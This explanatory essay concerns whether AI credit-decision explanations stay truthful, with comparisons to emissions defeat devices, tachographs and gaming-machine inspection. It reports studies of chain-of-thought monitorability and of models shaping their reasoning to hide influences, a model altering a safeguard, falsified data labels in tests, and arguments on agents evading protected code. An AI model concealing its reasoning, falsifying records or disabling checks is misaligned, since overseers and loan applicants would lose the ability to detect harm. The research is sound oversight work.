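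In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models influenced by a biasing feature justified their answers without mentioning it. By 2025 the leading systems were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, in which such models often disclosed their use of a hint less than 20% of the time. Other researchers found that reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones. According to *Lie to Me*, one of these comparisons covered three reasoning models but used only one kind of hint, which tested whether the model would go along with the user's opinion.

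Researchers can also cut the chain of thought short, reword it or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after losing half of its reasoning, that half probably did not matter. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses inserted errors and argues that the difficulty of the task affects how much the written reasoning matters. This is a bad sign for routine credit decisions, because a capable model may find a loan file easy enough to decide without writing anything down. The reasons it writes could then have little effect on its decision.

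### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The newest detailed results concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI tests its models for monitorability, which it defines in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models.

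In these tests, Astra does a task and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as the monitor. The monitor sees Astra's reasoning, its actions and final answer, or all of these, and answers a question about what Astra did. Some questions are about hints. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. Catching 80% and clearing 90% gives a score of 0.72, and flagging everything gives zero.

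OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning. Astra often writes a brief chain of thought that omits the evidence the monitor needs, and sometimes it writes almost nothing. In several tests, the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. The gap did not close in a test with health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. A loan officer's hunch could influence a refusal in the same way, and the inspector would read a plausible explanation about card balances.

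But Astra's final answers in that test disclosed the patient's influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and the same was true in a test based on science questions. This difference matters for explanation requirements because an applicant reads the final letter, not the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of openly released models, also treats final answers and chains of thought separately. An inspector may learn more from comparing the two than from reading either alone. Two tests are too few, however, to establish that Astra's final answers are generally more truthful.

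Astra can also control its chain of thought much better than earlier models. Researchers measure this by giving a model an instruction about its reasoning, such as not to use the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. OpenAI considered this good because a model that cannot shape its reasoning cannot easily disguise it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions only 0.3% of the time when its chain of thought was 10,000 characters long.

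Six months later, OpenAI compared three of its models on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 is not directly comparable, because longer reasoning is harder to control, but the rise across these three models is large enough to matter. Astra was following a user's instruction in these tests, so they measure its ability to shape its reasoning, not how often it would do so unprompted. But a lender could instruct the model never to mention gender in its reasoning, and would now have a fair chance of getting a chain of thought that left it out, even if gender had influenced the decision.

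OpenAI does not yet know the cause. In earlier models, according to The Decoder, one common form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) made the chain of thought much less controllable. In Astra, control increased during reinforcement learning and rose along with the model's ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning. These results supersede a more reassuring finding in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, which reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully.

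Outsiders have looked to Astra's design to explain the change in control. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation between one written word and the next. OpenAI is quite confident that this is not the cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) said that safety researchers were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

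OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. A cheaper option for a lender is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI's December study found that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing cost a monitorability tax. A few more cents per refusal would be modest, and a lender that uses a scorecard for the decision would not have to pay it.

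### Why developers keep graders away from the reasoning

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A developer has to decide whether the grader should see the chain of thought.

The lender's model might learn to count an applicant's gender against her and write this in its reasoning. If a grader deducts points for that reasoning, the model can improve its score either by no longer using gender or by no longer mentioning it. The second change may be easier to learn. The model would then keep discriminating, and the inspector could no longer find evidence of it in the reasoning.

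If the grader sees only the decision and the letter, training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the chain of thought may therefore reveal things that training rewards the model for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. In an experiment in OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a monitor that read a model's reasoning was much better at catching the model cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions and outputs.

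OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of its reasoning. If so, avoiding direct grading was not enough to keep the reasoning monitorable. Training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the letter, and what it learns about one may carry over to the other.

The practice also depends on software working as intended. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic was trying to avoid such errors, and the public knows about this one because the company reported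 it. A lender that trains its own model has no comparable habit of disclosure and probably has no one assigned to check for these errors.

Outsiders are beginning to check such claims. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Their work will include assessing whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

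Even a perfect separation would protect only the private reasoning. The letter is an output, so any lender that trains its model on customer satisfaction, complaints or legal review is grading the explanation the applicant receives. To get truthful letters, the lender would have to reward truthfulness, which requires first finding out what caused each decision. Planting hints and changing inputs are among the few ways to find out.

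### Agents that write the software around them

AI systems now write much of the software at the companies that build them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This self-reported figure doesn't measure how closely people checked the code. With a share that large, Claude probably wrote some of the software that logs, tests and monitors its later versions.

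Lenders that use coding agents may soon be in the same position. An agent might write the explanation method, the notice program and the tests meant to catch errors in both. If it misunderstands what counts as a principal reason, it could build the same mistake into the tests, and the faulty code would pass. This could happen without any motive on the agent's part. The separate gateway described earlier limits what an agent can change directly, but people still have to review any gateway code the agent drafts.

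OpenAI has estimated how often Astra takes seriously unwanted actions in ordinary programming work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending while another model simulated the computer's responses. A monitor then looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, a category that includes disabling monitoring systems. It flagged 34 of Astra's endings (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). In one of the flagged cases, Astra altered a safeguard that blocked a change the user had asked for.

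At Astra's rate, a lender whose agent did 10,000 maintenance tasks a year could expect about six such actions, of which perhaps none would involve explanations. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's programmers do different work from a lender's, and the monitor can miss things or raise false alarms. The simulation was fairly realistic, since a judge model mistook the new version for the original 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

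Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception about records. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified them in 36 of 100. Apollo cautioned against reading much into the low rate, because Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% to 51% of samples and Apollo had only three days for testing.

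These figures suggest that current agents seldom interfere with safeguards or records without being asked, and that the newer model does so less often than the older one. They do not support a prediction that agents will routinely delete their explanation code. But a lender's agent runs all year, and a single deletion could affect every letter the lender sends until someone notices.

### Would a goal-directed system remove the code on purpose?

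Some theorists expect more capable systems to behave worse, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more ability, more resources and less interference. Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2008. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) restates the standard argument and then disputes part of it.

By this argument, an agent whose only goal is to process applications quickly would have a reason to delete its explanation method if each explanation took a fifth of a second. It would have another reason if the explanations might lead people to stop it. The argument assumes that the agent has a narrow goal, but not that it is hostile. Developers train current models to respect users' limits as well as to finish tasks, which may be why the rates in OpenAI's simulation are low.

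The lender could make explanations part of the agent's goal, so that a decision counts as finished only when it comes with reasons. The agent would then gain nothing by deleting them. It would still have an incentive to give reasons that take little effort, such as the same plausible sentence for everyone, unless the goal also rewarded accuracy.

Another remedy is to put the explanation code where the system cannot modify it. A familiar objection is that a capable system may still get around the requirement. It could write a new program without the restriction and give that program its work, find a flaw in the protection, or persuade someone to remove the protection. One response is to have the protected code also check any program to which the system delegates work. But then a fixed checker has to judge a program that may be more capable than the checker, which is not obviously easier than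 having people judge it.

The objection is weaker for a lender's system than for a general-purpose AI. A replacement program would still have to send its letters through the gateway, whose checks are simple and don't depend on how the program works. However, a letter with a false list of factors would still pass.

Salib, a law professor, thinks AI systems would have good reasons not to improve themselves. A more capable successor might have different goals and would be better at pursuing them, so it could threaten the original AI just as a highly capable AI could threaten people. Giving the successor the same training goal would not solve the problem, because systems often learn something slightly different from what their training rewarded. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it learned to collect them all.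 When researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Salib expects AI systems to gain three abilities in order of difficulty. They would first recognise the risk in improving themselves, then become able to do it, and only later be able to make sure that a successor keeps the same goals. A system that developed in this order would understand the danger before it could remove it, so it would hold off on improving itself.

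Salib's argument gives a lender little protection. Deleting a notice program leaves the agent's trained weights and goals unchanged, so the agent would have none of the reasons to hesitate that he describes. The lender, not the model, decides whether to retrain. Salib also limits his claim to systems that have some awareness of their own goals, and warns separately about narrow tools that people use to improve AI. A system that feared its successors would want to understand them, so it might even build good explanation methods for its own use, though it would have no particular reason to share the results.

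Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, considers systems that can edit both their behaviour and the tests they use to evaluate and describe themselves. He represents an update as an operation U and the system's self-description as R. [U, R] means UR − RU, the difference between describing before updating and updating before describing. If it is zero, the order makes no difference and the description is stable.

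Perrier assumes that the self-description R is built from the tests in D and from parts that the update U leaves alone. He then proves that [U, R] is a sum of terms, each of which contains [U, D]. Every term is therefore zero if the update does not disturb the tests. An update that disturbs them will generally change the self-description too, unless the terms cancel or vanish.

The refused loan is a simple example, because the main reason for the refusal depended on the comparison group. Suppose the lender's agent switches the comparison from applicants who narrowly passed to all applicants. The record will list card use as the main reason if the agent describes the refusal before the switch, but time in the job if it does so afterwards.

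The theorem treats updates, tests and descriptions as linear operations, but real software may not behave that way. It also does not show that the later description is false, since an agent might replace a bad test with a better one. It does give a reason not to rely on a system's own account to judge whether that account has changed. Perrier notes that ordinary software gets its continuity from outside, through version control, deployment systems, attestation and institutional records. A lender can likewise keep the January test and its comparison group on a machine that the agent cannot write to. An examiner could then run the old and new tests on the same refusal and see that the reason changed because of the agent's edit, not anything the applicant did.

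## What happened to other mandated recording and control software

Car makers, truck owners, hauliers and casinos all run software that the law requires to control or record something, and all of them can gain by altering it. Their history should show whether rules about editable software can be enforced, and the evidence is mixed.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US law limits new cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator, CARB, relied on a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Software in a modern diesel controls the equipment that cleans the exhaust, so whether the car passes depends on that software.

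Volkswagen's engineers began designing a new diesel engine in 2006 and found that they could not make it both clean enough for the new emissions limits and attractive enough to buyers, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. So they programmed the cars to recognise the published emissions test. A car met the limit on the test rollers but emitted up to 40 times as much NOx on the road.

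Parts began to fail in some of the Volkswagen cars around 2012, and the engineers suspected the cars were spending too much time in test mode. They made the software better at recognising a test, partly by using the angle of the steering wheel, and sent the update to existing cars. Volkswagen told regulators that the update dealt with durability and emissions problems.

Volkswagen had built the cheating code into the cars it submitted for certification, and the same program ran in the laboratory and on the road. Checks for later alterations, including code signing and attestation, would therefore not have exposed the original scheme.

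Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. After they published their results in March 2014, CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen why its cars polluted so much more outside the laboratory. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen staff responded with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. The regulators could keep pressing despite these false explanations because they could test the cars themselves.

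The EPA issued Volkswagen its first notice of violation on 18 September 2015, covering roughly 499,000 cars, according to the Congressional Research Service. A second notice in November covered larger engines from model year 2014 onwards. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that Volkswagen then admitted the software had been in all its American 3-litre diesels since 2009. The final US total was about 590,000 cars, and Volkswagen reportedly installed the software in 11 million worldwide.

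Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, or about $7,300 for each American car. Two earlier settlements, worth $14.7 billion and $1 billion, bring the total to about $34,000 a car. The company also had to accept an outside monitor for at least three years and test its cars with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed it. Prosecutors charged six executives and employees.

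Very large penalties were therefore possible, but for years Volkswagen had little reason to expect them, because regulators tested its cars under conditions the software could recognise. Volkswagen was not the only manufacturer to use such software. The engine maker Cummins later settled a case over illegal devices in more than 600,000 RAM pickup trucks, agreeing to pay what the EPA called a record Clean Air Act penalty.

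### Emission controls on diesel pickups

American diesel pickups leave the factory with filters, catalysts and software that clean their exhaust, and a diagnostic system that turns on a warning light when something fails. The Clean Air Act prohibits anyone from knowingly removing or disabling these controls. It also prohibits companies from making, selling or installing parts whose main effect is to defeat them.

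An owner or a repair shop can alter a truck's emissions controls after the sale, usually with replacement software from a specialist company. The trade calls complete removal a "delete". The software also stops the diagnostic system from reporting that the equipment is missing. Some owners want to avoid the cost of maintaining the controls, and others want more power or better fuel economy.

Most of what the government knows about the scale of diesel truck tampering comes from the sellers' records. For EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), investigators collected sales figures through inspections, information requests and interviews. They assumed that each sale meant one altered truck, which was reasonable because sellers typically locked each copy of the software to a single vehicle's identification number to prevent customers from sharing it.

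The EPA estimated that owners and shops had removed the controls from about 557,000 heavier pickups between 2009 and 2019, or about 15% of the 3.8 million trucks of this class from model year 2003 or later. In North Dakota the estimate exceeded 25%. Sales records confirmed about 352,000 of the removals, or about 9% of the 3.8 million trucks. Investigators inferred the rest by assuming that the distributors whose records they held accounted for 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales.

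These numbers cover only the products the EPA had investigated, and the agency stressed that they did not estimate tampering nationwide. The count left out trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware, and 12 product lines for which the agency had no sales data. The true total may well be higher, though some of the inferred sales could be wrong.

The number of trucks is close to the number of cars in the Volkswagen case, but hundreds of thousands of owners had their trucks altered, rather than one company deciding for all of them. The EPA cannot realistically pursue those owners one by one. Its 2020 policy concentrates on companies and repair shops, according to Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026). EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* reports that from the 2020 to the 2023 financial year, the agency finished 172 civil cases, with $55.5 million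 in penalties, and 17 criminal cases, with a total of 54 months of incarceration.

The law allowed a civil penalty of up to $4,819 for each device in 2020, but settlements can be far smaller. Rudy's Performance Parts and its owner agreed to pay a $7 million civil penalty for selling or installing more than 250,000 devices, according to the EPA. That is at most $28 a device, so the penalty was less than the company's profit if it made more than $28 on each one. The company and its owner also pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

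Criminal enforcement has largely stopped since then. In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over these devices. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reported that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. In March a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented the company.

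The legal argument behind the change was about whether the Clean Air Act covers the recording software. The Act makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device "required to be maintained" under it, as the National Agricultural Law Center explains. Tracy Coiteux, a repair shop owner whom a jury convicted in 2024, argued on appeal that the Act does not require anyone to maintain a truck's diagnostic system. The trial judge had found the charges proper, and tampering with this software could also be a crime according to an internal EPA memo. The government nevertheless adopted the defence's view and dismissed her case while the appeal was pending. A legislature that requires explanation code to be kept running should expect similar arguments about what the requirement covers.

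The civil ban and state laws against tampering remain. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president asked the EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles, which would not cover deletes. The EPA still brings small civil cases, as its *Expedited Settlement Agreement for Clean Air Act Mobile Source Violations* (2026) with a tuning shop in Spokane shows. But civil enforcement has weakened more generally. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026) counted 16 federal lawsuits against polluters of all kinds in the year from 20 January 2025, 76% fewer than in the Biden administration's first year.

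In July 2026 the EPA also proposed to remove a control that works without inspectors. Many diesel engines need a fluid that helps clean the exhaust, and their software cuts the engine's power if the fluid runs out. Like the gateway that holds back a letter with no reasons, this prevents the operator from carrying on as normal without complying. Several environmental groups object in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that ending the power cuts would encourage tampering. They calculate that if only 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total NOx from heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could rise by as much as 38%.

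### Tachographs in European lorries

Tired lorry drivers cause crashes, so European Union law limits their hours. A driver must normally take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel. Most lorries over 3.5 tonnes must carry a tachograph, a device that records driving time, speed and distance. Since 2006, new lorries have needed a digital one.

The driver and the haulage company both have access to the tachograph, and both may earn more if it shows rest while the lorry is moving. A dishonest workshop can help them. The designers therefore assumed that the operator might cheat. A sensor on the gearbox sends encrypted signals to the recording unit in the cab, and an approved workshop pairs the two so that a substituted sensor will not go unnoticed. The workshop also seals the connections and inspects the equipment at least every two years. Newer units check the sensor's signals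 against a second source of motion data.

Police and transport inspectors can stop a lorry at the roadside to check whether its tachograph has been altered. They can download its records, examine the seals and compare the recorded journey with fuel receipts or toll data. If something looks wrong, they can send the lorry to a workshop for closer examination. The latest tachographs also transmit a short report to inspectors' equipment as the lorry passes, including signs of a sensor fault or a break in the power supply. Inspectors use this report to choose which lorries to stop, but EU law does not let them impose a fine based on the report alone.

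It is uncertain how many tachographs give false records. Inspectors regularly find manipulated ones, but they tend to stop lorries that already look suspicious, so the share they find is a poor guide to the share among all lorries. A clever manipulation may also pass a roadside check.

Each EU country sets its own fines. More seriously, a haulier that cheats to gain a few hours of driving time could lose its licence, and with it the whole business. The licence depends on the company's good repute. EU law counts using a device to falsify tachograph records among the most serious offences, and when a company is found to have done this, the national authority must consider whether the company has lost its good repute.

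### Casino gaming machines

A slot machine's program determines how often the machine pays out, and players cannot see the program. Nevada, like many other places with legal casinos, requires manufacturers to hold a licence and get each program approved before a casino may use it. A laboratory examines the program, and the regulator keeps a record of the approved version.

A manufacturer, a casino technician or a company that runs gambling machines in bars could try to install a different program. In the late 1980s Nevada regulators accused one such company, American Coin, of running video poker machines whose programs withheld the biggest jackpots. Players would have struggled to prove this. With good play, a royal flush, the top hand, comes up about once in 40,000 hands, but even an honest machine has a 37% chance of dealing none in that many. Someone would need to record about 200,000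 hands before the chance of an honest machine dealing none fell below 1%.

Inspectors can check a machine much more quickly than by waiting for a suspicious run of hands. They visit the casino, open the machine and compare the installed program's hash with the approved version's. Casinos also record what each machine takes in and pays out, and a machine that departs too far from its expected rate attracts attention.

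The method depends on the inspectors' honesty. In the early 1990s, Ron Harris checked gaming software for flaws at Nevada's Gaming Control Board. He used his position to alter machines so that they would pay out to people who inserted coins in a certain sequence. The scheme was discovered only after he turned to keno, a lottery-like game, and an accomplice's large win made casino staff in Atlantic City suspicious. A regulator who checks explanation code with her own software would need someone else to check that software.

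No good public figure exists for how many gaming machines run altered programs. The best-known Nevada cases are few and old, which may reflect effective inspection but could also mean that some cheating goes unnoticed. A company caught cheating can lose its licence, and individuals can go to prison, as Harris did.

### The four industries compared

| | Volkswagen | Diesel pickups | Tachographs | Gaming machines |
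|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law required | Cars within NOx limits | Working emission controls | A true record of driving time | An approved program |
| Who could alter it | The manufacturer | Owners, repair shops, software sellers | Drivers, hauliers, workshops | Manufacturers, machine operators, technicians, inspectors |
| How regulators found alterations | Tests on the road | Sellers' records and inspections | Seals, second sensors, roadside checks | Comparison with the approved version, payout accounts |
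| How common | About 590,000 US cars | About 557,000 trucks in the cases investigated, 2009–2019 | No reliable rate | No reliable rate; few well-known cases |
| Penalty | About $20 billion in the US; six people charged | Mostly civil penalties on sellers; federal criminal cases dropped in 2026 | National fines; possible loss of licence | Loss of licence; prison |

Four cases, two of them without a reliable rate, are too few to show exactly which safeguard made the difference. An industry with few inspectors can also look honest only because violations go undetected. Still, the two cases with reliable rates clearly show what went wrong.

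Volkswagen was a single, easily identified company with a great deal to lose, yet it cheated successfully until somebody measured its cars' exhaust outside the official test. Having few operators to watch therefore helps little if regulators see only what the operators want them to see. Once independent measurements existed, though, the small number of culprits made them easier to punish.

With the pickups, by contrast, tampering was easy to detect by testing a truck, since the EPA's tests of altered trucks found 30 to 300 times the normal NOx. But the trucks had hundreds of thousands of owners, and private owners have no haulage or gaming licence to lose. The government had more success pursuing the sellers, because only 28 companies made the products behind its estimate. If lenders could buy software for falsifying refusal letters, regulators could pursue its sellers in the same way. But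 if a lender's own engineers added one line to the notice program, there would be no sales record to trace.

Hauliers are also numerous, but the authorities have made them easier to supervise. An inspector can stop a lorry without warning and has a legal right to the tachograph's data, and the company needs its licence to stay in business. Regulators have the same powers over casinos, and far fewer premises to inspect. They also examine a gaming program before they approve it, so a matching hash shows that a machine is running code they have examined, which it would not have shown for a Volkswagen.

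A licensed lender is in a similar position to a casino or a haulier. Financial regulators in many countries can send examiners into its offices and can restrict or withdraw its permission to lend. That is a far greater threat than most of the fines authorities have imposed under explanation laws. A landlord who runs a downloaded model on his laptop is closer to the owner of a pickup, but he does not have to buy anything from a company that keeps sales records.

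### Measuring exhaust and measuring reasons

The comparison is weak because anyone with the right equipment can measure the NOx in exhaust gas, whatever the manufacturer claims, but no instrument can show an inspector why a lender refused a loan. How much this matters depends on what has happened to the explanation code.

Deleting the explanation code hardly matters, because a missing explanation is as easy to observe as dirty exhaust and easier to observe than a missing filter under a truck.

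A lender could switch off explanations selectively, as Volkswagen did with its emissions controls, and the same remedy applies. The regulator should sample letters the lender has already sent to real applicants, or submit test applications that look exactly like real ones. She can detect this failure without inspecting the lender's software, because she only needs to check whether each letter gives specific reasons.

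The comparison with tachographs only partly holds when a false explanation is substituted for the real one. If a tachograph falsely shows that a driver was resting, a toll record can contradict it. If a lender's letter gives time in the job as the reason for a refusal, an inspector has to check it against the calculation inside the lender's model. The inspector can repeat that calculation for a scorecard, but for a more complicated model, two legitimate methods may give different reasons.

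Emissions regulators avoid that kind of dispute by prescribing the test. If a regulator of AI explanations did the same, a lender could prepare for the test, as Volkswagen prepared for the published sequence of speeds. The regulator would therefore also need tests that the lender could not predict, just as Volkswagen could not predict the road tests.

Explanations can become outdated without any tampering, and the tachograph is the best guide to this problem. It converts turns of the wheel into distance, so fitting tyres of a different size makes it inaccurate even if nobody touches the recording unit. EU law therefore requires recalibration after such a change, as well as regular inspections. Similarly, a lender would retest its explanation method whenever it retrained the model. A gaming inspector's method of comparing files with their approved versions would help only if the regulator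 had approved the model and the explanation method as a pair. Otherwise, each file could match its own approved version even though the explanation method no longer suited the model.

In all four industries, people decided to make the alterations. They held meetings, bought products or recruited accomplices, which left traces that investigators could look for. If monthly retraining gradually teaches a language model to give the reasons that cause the fewest complaints, there may be no such decision for investigators to find.
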